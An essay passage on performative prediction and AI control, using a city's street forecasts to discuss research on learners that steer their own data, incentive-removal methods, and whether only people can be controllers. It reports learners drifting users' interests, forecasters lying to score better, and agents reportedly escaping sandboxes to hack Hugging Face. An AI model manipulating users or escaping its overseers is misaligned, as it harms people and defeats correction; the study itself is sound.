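Oesterheld and colleagues find that the error can't exceed the strength of the forecast's influence, multiplied by how steeply the expected score rises for more extreme probabilities and divided by how sharply the rule penalizes misreporting. For yes-or-no questions, a designer who can put a limit on the influence can therefore choose a rule that keeps the error as small as desired. They prove that no rule can do this for questions with more than two answers, such as whether a street will grow, shrink or stay the same.

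### When a learner finds this route

Training may never find a low steering term, even when one is available. Ordinary retraining treats the latest data as fixed, so it reduces only the learning term. Suppose the city publishes a forecast of 60 percent for a street where the true chance is 58 percent. Retraining lowers the forecast to match. Raising it would have reduced the total loss, but this can't be learned from the latest data. Oesterheld and colleagues find that retraining, repeated gradient descent (adjusting a model in small steps to reduce its loss) and prediction markets all end at or near forecasts that come true.

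A learner could discover the benefit of steering by comparing what happens after different forecasts. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) note in *Performative Power* that a company can do this by running randomised experiments on its users or by modelling how people will respond to each version of its system.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that a learner can also start to steer without anyone intending it. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's data that the algorithm itself causes. An incentive to cause such a shift exists whenever the shift would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if enough training would lead the learner to act on it more often than it would by chance.

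Researchers built two very simple tests of whether a learning method keeps the incentive hidden. In one, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number is not random in the next round. The learner can therefore make a worse prediction now to get an easier problem later.

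The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set the agent to value only the current reward, so it should defect every time. An agent that cooperates is giving up reward now for more later, which its designers tried to prevent.

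Learners trained the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best. This is a form of meta-learning, in which an outer training loop adjusts the learning process itself. With this added, many learners failed, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each learner was still trained only on immediate reward, but those that happened to have made their surroundings easier scored better, so the outer loop copied them. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, also failed the dilemma in three of five runs without any outer loop. It usually repeated its previous move, so its estimate of the value of cooperating now wrongly included the benefit of having cooperated last time.

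As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits the next learner to arrive. Failures fell close to the level of ordinary training in most tests. Context swapping did not work in their simulation of a news recommender, where users become more interested in the topics they see and return more often if they like the recommendations. Population-based training made this recommender more accurate but also made users' interests drift further. The extra drift appeared only once accuracy passed 60 percent, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly accurate before it can exploit its influence.

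These experiments are small and date from 2020, but many organisations use some kind of outer loop. If the city renewed the contract of whichever forecasting supplier had the best record, it would be selecting for accuracy without asking how the supplier achieved it. A supplier whose forecasts moved money decisively toward some streets and away from others could win the contract without planning to influence anything.

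Hudson lists several ways such behaviour could arise, including economic competition and models that search possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. It could also arise in a model that learned from historical data it could not affect, if the model keeps maximising its score once it can influence events. Language models first learn from a fixed body of text, which their predictions can't alter. But Krueger and colleagues warn that any training on human feedback brings back the opportunity to influence events, since a system can get better feedback by changing what people like.

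### Removing the incentive

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to find such opportunities before training. A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable when its expected score would change if that variable responded to some different decision while everything else responded to the actual one. This must hold whichever of its best strategies the system follows. Such an incentive is possible if and only if a diagram of causes and effects has a chain of arrows from the system's decision to the variable and on to the score.

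In Everitt and colleagues' main example, a recommender chooses posts and earns a reward when the user clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the recommender may have an incentive to change the opinions. For instance, if emotional users are easier to predict, posts that stir up strong emotions would raise the click rate. Everitt and colleagues propose basing the reward on predicted clicks instead, using a separate model of what the user would click on without the influence of earlier posts. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward, but the recommender still gains by choosing posts that the user would like. One way to train the separate model would be to use posts that people saw individually.

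The city could also break the chain by picking some streets at random, keeping their forecasts secret, and scoring the system only on those streets. The published forecasts would then have no effect on the score, as long as they didn't draw shops away from those streets. But the system would learn how streets fare without a published forecast, so its published forecasts would be wrong wherever publishing them changed the outcome.

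Removing an agent's incentive to influence something doesn't remove its influence, and Everitt and colleagues explicitly leave side effects out of their definition. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) illustrate the difference with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, and an ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The modified agent calculates its reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did, so it has no reason to push them and takes the long way round. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

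Farquhar and colleagues also applied the method to the news recommender from Krueger and colleagues. Users' interests still drifted, but more slowly than before, and the recommender lost little accuracy. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some drift, because the simulation made people more interested in anything they saw. Context swapping slowed learning at first, which reduced the drift, but it later improved accuracy and so increased the drift. They conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended influence is harmless.

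Asking for forecasts of what would happen under each possible decision creates a new problem, because a forecaster can sometimes score better by lying. Suppose the city will choose whichever of two plans gives Canal Street the better chance, and the true chances are 50 percent under plan A and 25 percent under plan B. If the forecaster is honest, the city chooses plan A and the forecaster's average logarithmic score is −0.69. If the forecaster instead reports 20 percent for plan A and the true 25 percent for plan B, the city chooses plan B. The forecaster's average score then improves to −0.56 because the outcome of plan B is easier to predict.

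Hudson's solution is to ask two or more forecasters and score each one relative to the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the city toward the more predictable plan, because its rivals' scores rise by the same amount. He proves that when all the forecasters know the true probabilities, this competition leads them to give honest forecasts for the best plan and leads the city to choose it. So far he has tested the idea only in a toy environment, where it also removed manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned.

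### A recommender that responded to its users

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a real recommender on a large short-video platform. The company wanted to discourage unhealthy late-night viewing, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it promoted short videos of celebrities urging people to go to bed. It did this for a randomly chosen group of users and compared them with the rest. Late-night use in the chosen group rose by 14.75 percent during the campaign week, and total use rose by 2.18 percent. The increase lasted for several weeks after the campaign ended.

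In Luo and colleagues' explanation, the campaign revealed what users already liked. The recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content, which left it with little data to correct the mistake. The campaign produced that data, and after the reminders stopped, the system kept recommending related videos to the people who had responded.

If this explanation is right, the recommender was discovering an existing taste for celebrity videos. It could instead have been creating one, since people can grow to like what they see, and either process would produce more clicks. Luo and colleagues favour discovery because of which users and kinds of video accounted for the change. The experiment does establish that a temporary change in what people see can have a lasting effect through retraining, even when the company intended the opposite effect. It can't be used for Powers's test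 of whether the system was controlling how much people watched, because use rose from the start and the system had no fall to counteract.

### Measuring the power to steer

A company's ability to steer people is separate from its incentive to do so. Hardt and colleagues define performative power as the largest average change in people's data that a company could cause by changing its algorithm. In symbols, it is

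sup over *f* of (1/*N*) Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*))].

Here *z*(*u*) is person *u*'s data under the current algorithm, *z_f*(*u*) is what that data would be under an alternative *f*, and "dist" is the investigator's chosen measure of difference. The sum covers all *N* people, E averages over chance, and "sup" selects the alternative with the largest effect.

Suppose every street in the example has a forecast of 0.5 and the investigator measures changes in the chance of thriving. The city could move each street's chance from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1, so its performative power is 0.4. If a rule prevented it from changing any forecast by more than ten percentage points, its power would fall to 0.08. The figure therefore depends on what the company can do as well as on how people respond.

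Hardt and colleagues prove that a company with little performative power can gain little from steering, so it does nearly as well by learning from existing data. In their theoretical model, a monopoly has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each person, and competition between just two companies with interchangeable services can reduce that power to zero. To measure performative power, an investigator must estimate what would have happened under a different algorithm, but doesn't need to know what the company wants or whether it succeeds. The definition leaves open whether steering wrongs the people steered.

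Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, made such an estimate for online search. They wrote a browser extension, Powermeter, that acted each time a participant searched on Google or Bing. It randomly left the results page alone, swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. The changes took about 40 milliseconds, too fast for people to notice. The experiment covered about 57,000 searches by 85 people from September 2023 to January 2024, and almost all the clicks were on Google.

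Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42 percent. In the detailed results, its share of all clicks fell from 43 to 24 percent, a drop of about 44 percent. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. When combined with the effect of advertisements and shopping boxes, a one-place drop cut clicks by 66 percent, but that figure applies only to the 3.2 percent of searches where Google would normally show a shopping box. The researchers' extension never added anything to a page, so they worked out the combined effect by comparing pages where these elements were hidden with pages where they appeared and the result was lower.

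The participants were people the researchers knew and trusted, so they may not be typical. But the European Commission had found a similar effect in Britain for a two-place drop during its Google Shopping case. The estimate is a lower bound on Google's power over clicks, because Google could make much larger changes than the extension did.

Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. Each ordering was therefore close to performatively stable, and a search engine that judged its ranking by clicks would find support for almost any order. But Google's first choice got more clicks in the top position than other results did when they were placed there, so the ranking also reflected what people were looking for. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues could separate the effect of position from the effect of relevance only because they changed the order at random.

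### Side effect, steering and control

A disturbance can show whether a system's influence is a side effect, a way of improving its score, or control over the street. Suppose again that tram works lower the street's chance of thriving, which is now 0.8*p*, by ten percentage points.

If the city keeps retraining its system, the forecast falls from 50 percent to 40, then to 32, and on toward zero, and the street's chance falls with it. This influence is a side effect of the system correcting its own errors.

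Before the first setback, a system that minimises its total loss might have been publishing 100 percent. If it continued to do so afterwards, its loss would double from 0.10 to 0.20. It switches to 0 instead, because that now makes failure certain and reduces its loss to zero. This is steering in the narrow sense, because the system lowers its loss by changing the street. By Powers's test, it doesn't control whether the street thrives, but it may control how predictable the street is, since it acts to cancel a disturbance to that predictability.

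Now suppose a system aims to keep the street's chance of thriving at 70 percent. Before the tram works, it publishes a forecast of 75 percent, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7. When the works begin, it raises the forecast to 87.5 percent, and the chance stays at 70. This system does control the street's prospects, but its forecasts become less accurate as it compensates for the disturbance. Its control has a limit, because if the works had lowered the street's chance by more than 20 points, even a forecast of 100 percent could not have kept it at 70.

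## The argument that only human agents can control

The system that holds a street's chance of thriving at 70 percent passes Powers's test, but many people would still deny that software can control anything. Some think a controller needs aims of its own, and others think it must be answerable for what it does. Some hold that people or companies are really in control whenever a machine seems to be. Others doubt that anyone has ever controlled something as complicated as a city, which would mean that people have no control to lose.

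### Aims of one's own

Under Dennett's definition, a controller can put something into whichever state it wants. If machines want nothing and have only the aims that people give them, it seems to follow that the person who sets a thermostat controls the room's temperature, and the thermostat is her tool rather than a controller.

Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, argue from biology that machines have no aims of their own. Organisms must find food and escape predators. They must also counteract entropy, roughly the tendency of ordered things to break down, by making their own chemical components and reproducing. Soto and Sonnenschein conclude that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency of their own, and that any agency they seem to have reflects that of their makers. This is relevant to control only if every controller must be an agent,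 which control engineers don't assume.

In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) discuss a chess robot, imagined by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, that kills to stop anyone from unplugging it. They argue that the robot's goal came either from a programmer or from another machine, which also had a designer, so the chain leads back to a human choice however long it is.

But where an aim came from doesn't determine whose aim it is now. A baker may want to run a bakery only because her parents raised her to want it, and she still controls the bakery. Anyone who thinks machines are different has to explain what makes an aim that came from others a person's own, without just requiring that its owner be alive.

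Soto and Sonnenschein could answer that an organism has something at stake because it has to keep rebuilding itself to survive, a process called autopoiesis. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that autopoiesis separates organisms from machines, and describes an AI system that he thinks meets a minimal version of the standard. He was replying to people who deny that AI could be conscious, and he also sees no reason why consciousness should require autopoiesis. It is at least as hard to see why control should require it. A computer that operates a dam's floodgates can hold the water at the level engineers chose, even though it depends on them for every spare part.

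Dennett himself set a low standard for wanting. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* recounts his example of a thermostat that closed its switch because it perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees and wanted it to be 65. According to the commentary, such descriptions are useful when they identify what varied behaviour has in common. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many signals, and no chemical explanation covers all of this behaviour and nothing else. The common element is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it.

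An ordinary thermostat probably doesn't meet this condition, since one simple mechanism explains everything it does. A more capable street system might. Suppose it raised Station Road's forecast when tram works drove customers away, published the list early when a rival shopping centre was about to open, and recommended the street to a cinema chain. These actions might have nothing in common except that they bring shoppers to Station Road. Someone who knew this goal could predict what the system would do next more easily than someone who had only read its code.

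If simple devices can have goals, too many things may seem to count as controllers. In *Inside every white box there are two black boxes trying to get out*, the cybernetician Ranulph Glanville (1982) observed that a thermostat controls the heating, but the room's temperature also makes the thermostat switch on and off. He concluded that which part of a feedback loop is the controller depends on one's point of view. But turning the thermostat's dial from 18 to 21 changes the temperature the room settles at, whereas the room has no dial that determines how often the thermostat switches. This difference is a reason to call the thermostat the controller, and it doesn't depend on anyone's feelings.

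Companies are a harder case for people who think a controller must be conscious, since Chin and colleagues count them as able to set goals without having experiences. A company does consist of people, who have experiences, but its goal needn't be theirs. A supermarket chain may take over a town's grocery trade while its cashiers want wages, its managers want promotion and its shareholders want dividends. The example shows that a controller can pursue a goal that none of the people in it personally cares about, though not that control could exist in a world without people.

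Requiring a controller to be able to change its own goals excludes the thermostat, but not machines in general. Whether a particular AI system can change its goals depends on how that system works.

### Authority and blame

A police officer who arrives at an accident and asks "Who is in control here?" is looking for someone who has the authority to give orders and may later have to explain what happened. The military definition of control likewise combines a commander's authority with responsibility for carrying out orders. If being in control means having authority and being open to blame, and only persons can have authority or deserve blame, then only persons can be in control.

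Timaite and Castelle (2025) defend a related view in *Agents without Agency*. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people attribute to one another in particular situations, not a property an individual has more or less of, and that it is inseparable from accountability. Some languages can mark this attribution in their grammar. Samoan, for example, can distinguish the boy in "the boy threw the rock" from the boy in "the boy fell", which gives anthropologists evidence of whom the speaker regards as an agent.

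Timaite and Castelle think that companies have an incentive to present their AI models as agents, because people may then blame the models for harm instead of the companies. But their account doesn't imply that only persons can be agents, because if agency is a status that people attribute, they can attribute it to software. In a study that Timaite and Castelle cite, some people who talked to chatbots regarded them as agents and others did not.

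The main problem with the argument from authority and blame is that it makes answerability part of the meaning of control. Suppose someone wants to prove that city officials must answer for what the forecasts did to Canal Street. If being in control already includes being answerable, she can't prove this by arguing that only people can be in control. The definition also makes it contradictory to say that a ruler controls a country and answers to nobody.

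A tyrant can control the newspapers, the courts and the police without having to justify himself to any of them, so control doesn't require accountability. The tyrant still deserves moral blame, but control doesn't require blameworthiness either. A three-year-old can keep her father at her bedside by crying whenever he gets up to leave. She reliably gets the result she wants and counteracts each disturbance to it, yet she has no authority over him, and it would be strange to blame her.

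People can also have authority without control. The captain of a ship with a jammed rudder is in charge of the ship and will have to explain a collision, but he can't change its course. "In charge" would be a clearer term when the question is about authority. The head of the forecasting office is in charge of the list, whether or not the list controls Canal Street.

Timaite and Castelle's concern about companies escaping blame doesn't depend on how anyone defines control. A city could require the supplier to answer for the forecasting system without first deciding whether the system is a controller, much as dog owners must answer for their dogs.

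### The people behind the machine

A program does nothing in the world by itself. People write it, choose its data, run it and act on its outputs, while its code and hardware limit what it can do. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that the people who design computational artefacts control how those artefacts behave. On this view, talk of machines taking control or getting out of control hides the control that people have.

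In *AI Anxiety*, Johnson and Verdicchio distinguish a program from an AI system, which also includes the people and institutions that give the program a use. They call the failure to notice these people "sociotechnical blindness", and they find it in stories where a superintelligent AI does not need humans. They compare such stories to imagining a stock exchange where trading programs keep running after the companies behind the shares are gone and nobody wants to make money.

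Under this argument, machines can be unpredictable. A robot that waters all the gardens in a neighbourhood might be in any of them, and its owners can't say which without watching it. But a machine's design still limits what it can do. A robot vacuum cleaner will never fly, because it doesn't have the parts. A Microsoft chatbot learned racial slurs from Twitter users and repeated them in its tweets, but it didn't learn to use internet banking. Omohundro's chess robot could stab someone only if it had an arm that could hold a knife and software that could guide the arm, and people would have had to provide these or the means of acquiring them.

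Hipólito and Podosky classify views about AI with two questions: whether people can control it, and whether it is free of values. The possible answers give four positions, and the table shows how each applies to the street forecasts.

| | People can control AI | People cannot control AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is value-free | **Instrumentalism:** the list is a neutral tool that the city can use well or badly | **Determinism:** such lists will spread whatever the city does, but they favour no particular values |
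| AI is value-laden | **Critical theory:** the list reflects the values of powerful people, and others can change it | **Substantialism:** the list imposes its own values on the city, and nobody can prevent this |

Hipólito and Podosky defend critical theory. They attribute AI's apparent lack of control to social and cultural power, and think the real danger comes from powerful bodies whose motives may conflict with the public interest. The city's definition of thriving shows how a forecast can contain values. The definition counts open shops, so by that measure a street does better when three vape shops replace one large, cheap grocer. Landlords may like this definition more than residents do, and the council could change it.

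Bahrami (2025), in *AIgemony*, similarly warns that speculation about the end of human dominance can distract people from the influence that key actors already have. Biilmann (2026), in *Natural pacing through human accountability*, makes a similar complaint about recent news reports. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, taken over a German programming wiki, and reportedly attacked RubyGems, which distributes software. Biilmann objected that the reports attributed these actions to the agents. He would have preferred "OpenAI carried out attacks on RubyGems". If staff at his own company, the web business Netlify, attacked a competitor, even unintentionally, he would find it hard to blame the company's cloud computing platform.

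Biilmann's account gives good reasons to hold OpenAI responsible, but it also describes a loss of control. He says researchers trained the agents without safeguards strong enough to keep them inside their sandboxes, which are closed environments for running software. OpenAI chose and paid for the training but didn't keep the agents where it meant them to stay. Chin and colleagues mention a smaller case, in which an Air Canada chatbot offered a discount against company policy. The airline had decided what the chatbot was for but failed to control what it told customers.

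A driver who neglects his brakes is to blame if his car runs away down a hill and crashes. He is to blame for losing control, so his blame doesn't show that he had control when the car crashed.

Johnson and Verdicchio accept much of this. "Inadequately bounded AI can go out of human control," they write in *AI Anxiety*, and they think this is already a real possibility for some systems. They add that people may still be able to switch the machines off, but doing so will have greater consequences as people come to depend on them. Even if human decisions lie behind any loss of control, as they claim, the loss can still be real.

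The limits of a machine's design are also less reassuring for an AI agent that can write code and use the internet than for a vacuum cleaner. An agent that can send requests to a website needs no extra hardware to attack it. The street system has even less equipment and only publishes 200 numbers a year, but bankers, shopkeepers and repair crews act on those numbers, so the system can affect anything these people can affect. Looking only for a robot arm and a knife would miss this influence, but Johnson and Verdicchio's own point that AI systems include people makes it easier to see.

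The claim that "people are in control" can also be false of each person involved. The supplier wrote the forecasting software, the city defined thriving, and the banks decided how to use the forecasts. Each might have been able to change part of the process, but perhaps none could have filled the shops on Canal Street. Johnson and Verdicchio point out that humans are not a single group and don't always have common interests.

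### Whether anyone was ever in control

In *Are We Losing Control?*, the engineer Edward Lee (2021) argues that people can't lose control of technology to AI because they have never controlled how it develops. He finds it absurd to suppose that 7.8 billion people collectively control anything. By the same reasoning, if nobody controlled Canal Street before the forecasts, perhaps nobody lost control of it afterwards.

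For most of his 40-year career, Lee believed that the software he designed resulted from his own decisions. He now calls this belief "digital creationism". In his view, programming languages, existing code and other tools shape a new program more than its designer's choices do, and its success depends largely on the culture that receives it. He borrows an example about Breton fishing boats from the French philosopher Alain. Builders copy existing boats, but a bad one sinks before anyone can copy it, so in a sense the sea designs the boats. Lee suggests that teenagers may have shaped Facebook more than its engineers did.

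Lee (2024) connects this view to accountability in *Are We In Control?*. Lee argues that even if designers made every decision ethically, we would have little assurance about the results, because technology and society change each other in ways nobody decided on.

The idea is older than AI. Pickering's *Cybernetics in the Anthropocene* describes a 1967 talk in which the anthropologist Gregory Bateson presented nature as interconnected feedback loops that limit one another. Bateson thought people could act on such a world but could not have what he called "lineal control" of it.

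Watson and Brezovec, who deny that outsiders can direct a social system, build partly on the work of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. They regard each social system as autopoietic, meaning that it reproduces itself by its own rules. Neri and Cordeiro (2025), who also build on Luhmann in *Reimagining Sociality in the Digital Age*, illustrate this with the video of George Floyd's murder by a Minneapolis police officer. The video was evidence for the legal system, news for the media and a reason to protest in politics. Likewise, the city can publish a low street forecast but can't dictate how others interpret it. A bank could see it as a risk, a newspaper as a story and a councillor as an argument for more money.

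According to Chin and colleagues, Watson and Brezovec compare political systems to "turbulent ecologies" and call control a fantasy that is collapsing. Watson and Brezovec propose "attunement" instead, which means shaping conditions. Chin and colleagues already count that as control when it works reliably. They reply that the disagreement is largely about framing, but that giving up the word "control" would make it harder to tell a government that can move an economy toward its goals from one that can't.

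Lee's own conclusion supports this reply. He denies that people ever had control, but says that they can still nudge technology and that gentle nudges can redirect even a supertanker. A crew that can reliably redirect a supertanker controls its course, even if it uses only gentle nudges.

The argument seems to work only because "control" can mean two things. If it means determining the outcome completely, nobody has ever controlled technology, but people can still lose the partial control they have. Suppose halving the rents on a failing street used to fill it with shops eight times in ten, but has worked only twice in ten since banks began lending according to the forecasts. On Shepherd's measure, the city's control has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2. If control means getting results fairly reliably by whatever methods work, losing it would mean losing the ability to nudge as well, but people have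 had some control in this sense.

Lee is more convincing about particular cases. He argues that privacy laws have done little for privacy and mostly produced small print and pop-ups that people accept without reading. If so, lawmakers could control what websites displayed but not how much personal information people gave away. He would rather educate the public about technology and use incentives and penalties to influence how people use it. Whether this would give lawmakers more control depends on how reliably it worked.

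Lee's view also doesn't support the idea that only humans can control things. He doubts that putting a person in charge of an autonomous weapon's decisions would make the weapon safe, because a machine might effectively control what that person decides.

### What would follow if only people could control

Even if one of these arguments succeeded, and no AI system could control anything, it would not follow that AI systems will always be under human control.

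The claim that an AI system cannot be a controller means that it controls nothing, while the claim that it is beyond control means, in the strongest sense, that no person controls it. Either claim can be true without the other, as four everyday cases show if machines can be controllers.

| | Someone controls it | Nobody controls it |
|---|---|---|
| It controls something | An office thermostat | An autopilot that keeps a plane at its cruising height after the pilots have passed out |
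| It controls nothing | A desk lamp | A wildfire |

If only people can be controllers, the thermostat and the autopilot belong in the bottom row with the lamp and the wildfire. But they stay in the same columns, because the office staff can still turn the thermostat down and nobody is there to land the plane.

The conclusion that people control every AI system requires a further premise, such as that someone controls everything a machine can do. Johnson and Verdicchio come closest to supplying it when they point out that code and hardware limit what a machine can do. Those limits rule out some behaviour, but they did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

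People could also still lose control without any AI gaining it, as Chin and colleagues point out. Their examples include courts flooded with fake evidence made with AI and research journals flooded with fake papers.

### Replacing "control" with "steering"

One could still decide to say that people control things and AI systems only steer them. This choice of words might affect whom people blame. If they take "controller" to mean "the one responsible", calling a system a controller could help its maker avoid blame, as Timaite and Castelle fear. But "steering" can make a powerful influence sound mild. Lee gives the example of Pokémon GO, a mobile game in which players walk around looking for virtual creatures, and businesses pay the developer, Niantic, to place creatures near their premises. The businesses get visitors whether one says that the game controls the players or steers them.

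The choice of word can also hide a practical difference. Suppose again that a street's chance of thriving is 0.1 + 0.8*p* when the city publishes the forecast *p*. Two cities each publish a forecast of 50 percent for such a street, which makes its chance 50 percent. Traders in both cities then repaint their shopfronts, which raises the street's chance by five percentage points for any given forecast.

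The first city's system only corrects its own errors, so retraining magnifies the traders' improvement from five points to 25, just as it magnified the harm from the tram works. The forecast and the street's chance both approach 75 percent, because 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.75.

The second city's system has the goal of keeping the street's chance at 50 percent, so it lowers the forecast to about 44 percent. Since 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.4375 = 0.5, the chance doesn't change. The traders have paid for the paint and gained nothing, and the system would also cancel any other improvement of a few points. Both systems steer their streets, so the traders couldn't judge whether repainting was worth the money just from knowing that a system steers.

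## Autonomy of the system and of the people it steers

The traders in the second city decided for themselves to repaint, and an unsupervised system cancelled the effect. Both could be called autonomous, but in different senses. A system is autonomous when it acts without direction from anyone else, whereas an autonomous person governs her own choices.

### Running unattended, choosing means and setting ends

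Engineers often use "autonomous" to mean only that a machine can work unattended. *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* defines a system as autonomous with respect to a set of goals and a set of uncertainties if it can achieve those goals under those uncertainties without outside intervention. An office thermostat meets this definition for keeping a room at 20 degrees through an ordinary winter, but not through a power cut. The definition doesn't specify how much the system decides or where its goals came from.

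A driverless taxi decides much more than a thermostat does. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that a passenger can name her destination but can't list every manoeuvre in advance, and that the taxi has no time to consult anyone before it avoids an accident. It therefore has to choose its own means. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, also had to choose its own means, and it found entirely new moves. Its developers argued that it played better as they removed human input, but its goal was always to win at chess.

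Setting one's own goals is a more demanding kind of autonomy. In *Autonomy*, Wheeler distinguishes machines that people put in control of a task, such as driving, from a machine that generates its own goals. He starts from the philosopher Margaret Boden's proposal that a system is more autonomous the more its own experience has shaped it, the more its behaviour arises from within rather than from an outside design, and the more it can examine and change its own workings. Wheeler thinks full autonomy also requires an agent to form a plan for its life and revise it as it learns.

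The street forecaster calculates its 200 numbers unattended, but it has hardly any choice of means. It can't install a pedestrian counter, publish early or call a landlord. It doesn't set its own goals either, because the city decided what to forecast and what counts as thriving.

In a July 2026 update, Chai and Railton write that people still specify most of the goals of today's AI agents, while the agents work out sub-goals and plans. An agent can do a great deal of unwanted damage without setting any end of its own, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face. But the line between means and ends is less clear when instructions are broad. An agent told to "keep the city's shopping streets busy" would have to decide what counts as busy and whether to sacrifice Canal Street for Station Road. A city council would normally treat those as decisions about ends.

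### Flying out of range

In *Elbow Room*, Dennett describes a remote-controlled aircraft that flies beyond the range of its transmitter. The person holding the transmitter has lost control of the aircraft, but the aircraft hasn't gained control of itself, so it is out of control. He contrasts this with a space probe whose engineers hand moment-to-moment control to the probe's own computers.

NASA made such a transfer with the two Viking spacecraft it launched to Mars in 1975. *The Autonomous Viking* (Hutchings, 1983) describes how the orbiters outlasted their planned mission while delays in controlling them from Earth increased. Over two years, the ground crew gradually made them autonomous, which helped keep them working until 1980.

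In 1999 NASA tested a more ambitious transfer of control on Deep Space 1. MIT Technology Review's *E.T.-Don't Call Home* (1999) explained that ground staff normally sent a spacecraft a detailed list of commands. The new software, Remote Agent, took general instructions and worked out the steps itself. According to NASA JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, this was the first time AI software had been in primary command of a spacecraft. The craft was nearly 120 million kilometres away, so a radio signal would have taken more than 13 minutes to get there and back. During the 48-hour test, Remote Agent chose how to pursue the goals people had set for it.

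The street forecaster could end up outside its operators' control, as the aircraft did. If the supplier went bankrupt, nobody at the city had the password, and the list kept appearing every January, the system would be out of everyone's reach but would have no more control of itself than before. The city could instead let the system manage its own data collection and retraining while an official kept the power to switch it off. The system would then control more of its own operation and still be within the official's reach.

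Wheeler also reports Dennett's point that someone can control a thing that controls itself by arranging the outside conditions to which it responds. For example, a driver may be fully in control of her car while the council gets her to use the ring road by closing a lane in the centre. The autonomy of the people who use AI systems is therefore a separate concern from the autonomy of the systems. According to a commentary from New Hampshire Public Radio (2017), Dennett expected people to become too dependent on machines, and this worried him more than the prospect of machines becoming autonomous and ruling over people.

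### An intervener who never has to act

Many philosophers once accepted that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt challenged this principle in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). In his example, Black wants Jones to do something but prefers not to reveal this. Black is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were going to decide against it, Black would step in and make him do it. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing.

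Frankfurt argues that someone can be responsible without having been able to do otherwise. In his example, Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have prevented it, but Jones is still responsible because Black played no part in his decision. Suppose that a bank's software predicts each loan officer's decisions and would block any loan to Canal Street before the officer could approve it. An officer who refuses such a loan on her own judgement can't use the software as an excuse, because it played no part in her decision.

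Critics ask how Black knows what Jones will decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the decision was already determined, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign is only reliable, Jones could still have decided differently after giving it, so he had an alternative. Alfred Mele and David Robb replied in 1998 with a version of the case that needs no prediction. In it, a process in a man's brain will make him decide at a certain moment unless he makes the same decision on his own at that moment, which he does.

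In Frankfurt's story, Black controls the outcome without affecting the reasoning behind Jones's decision. If Jones had a 90 percent chance of choosing what Black wanted, Black's readiness to intervene would raise the chance of that outcome to 100 percent. Black therefore steers the outcome in the wide sense, and he would pass Powers's test because he would cancel any disturbance. If Black could only predict the decision and not intervene, Jones would still have alternatives.

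### A designed life

In Mele's zygote argument, from his 2006 book *Free Will and Luck*, the other party acts long before the person decides anything. A goddess, Diana, lives in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. She wants a certain event to occur in 30 years. She uses her knowledge of the laws and the complete state of the universe to create a zygote that will grow into Ernie, a man who will judge it best to bring the event about and will then do so. In Mele's description, which Fischer quotes in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, the adult Ernie is mentally healthy and deliberates reliably, and no one has forced any relevant attitudes on him.

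The argument runs as follows:

1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie is neither free nor morally responsible for anything he does.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between Ernie's origin and that of any ordinary person in a deterministic universe.
3. Determinism therefore rules out freedom and responsibility.

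Manipulation arguments are objections to compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* describes a family of these arguments. Each starts with a manipulated person who meets the compatibilists' conditions for freedom but seems unfree. The next premise is that determined people are no different.

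Some compatibilists accept that Ernie is free. Fischer imagines that a couple conceives Ernie by accident and that he grows up in a deterministic universe to do exactly the same things. A compatibilist has no reason to think this Ernie is unfree, and it is hard to see why a goddess's plan from before his birth should make any difference to how he deliberates at 30.

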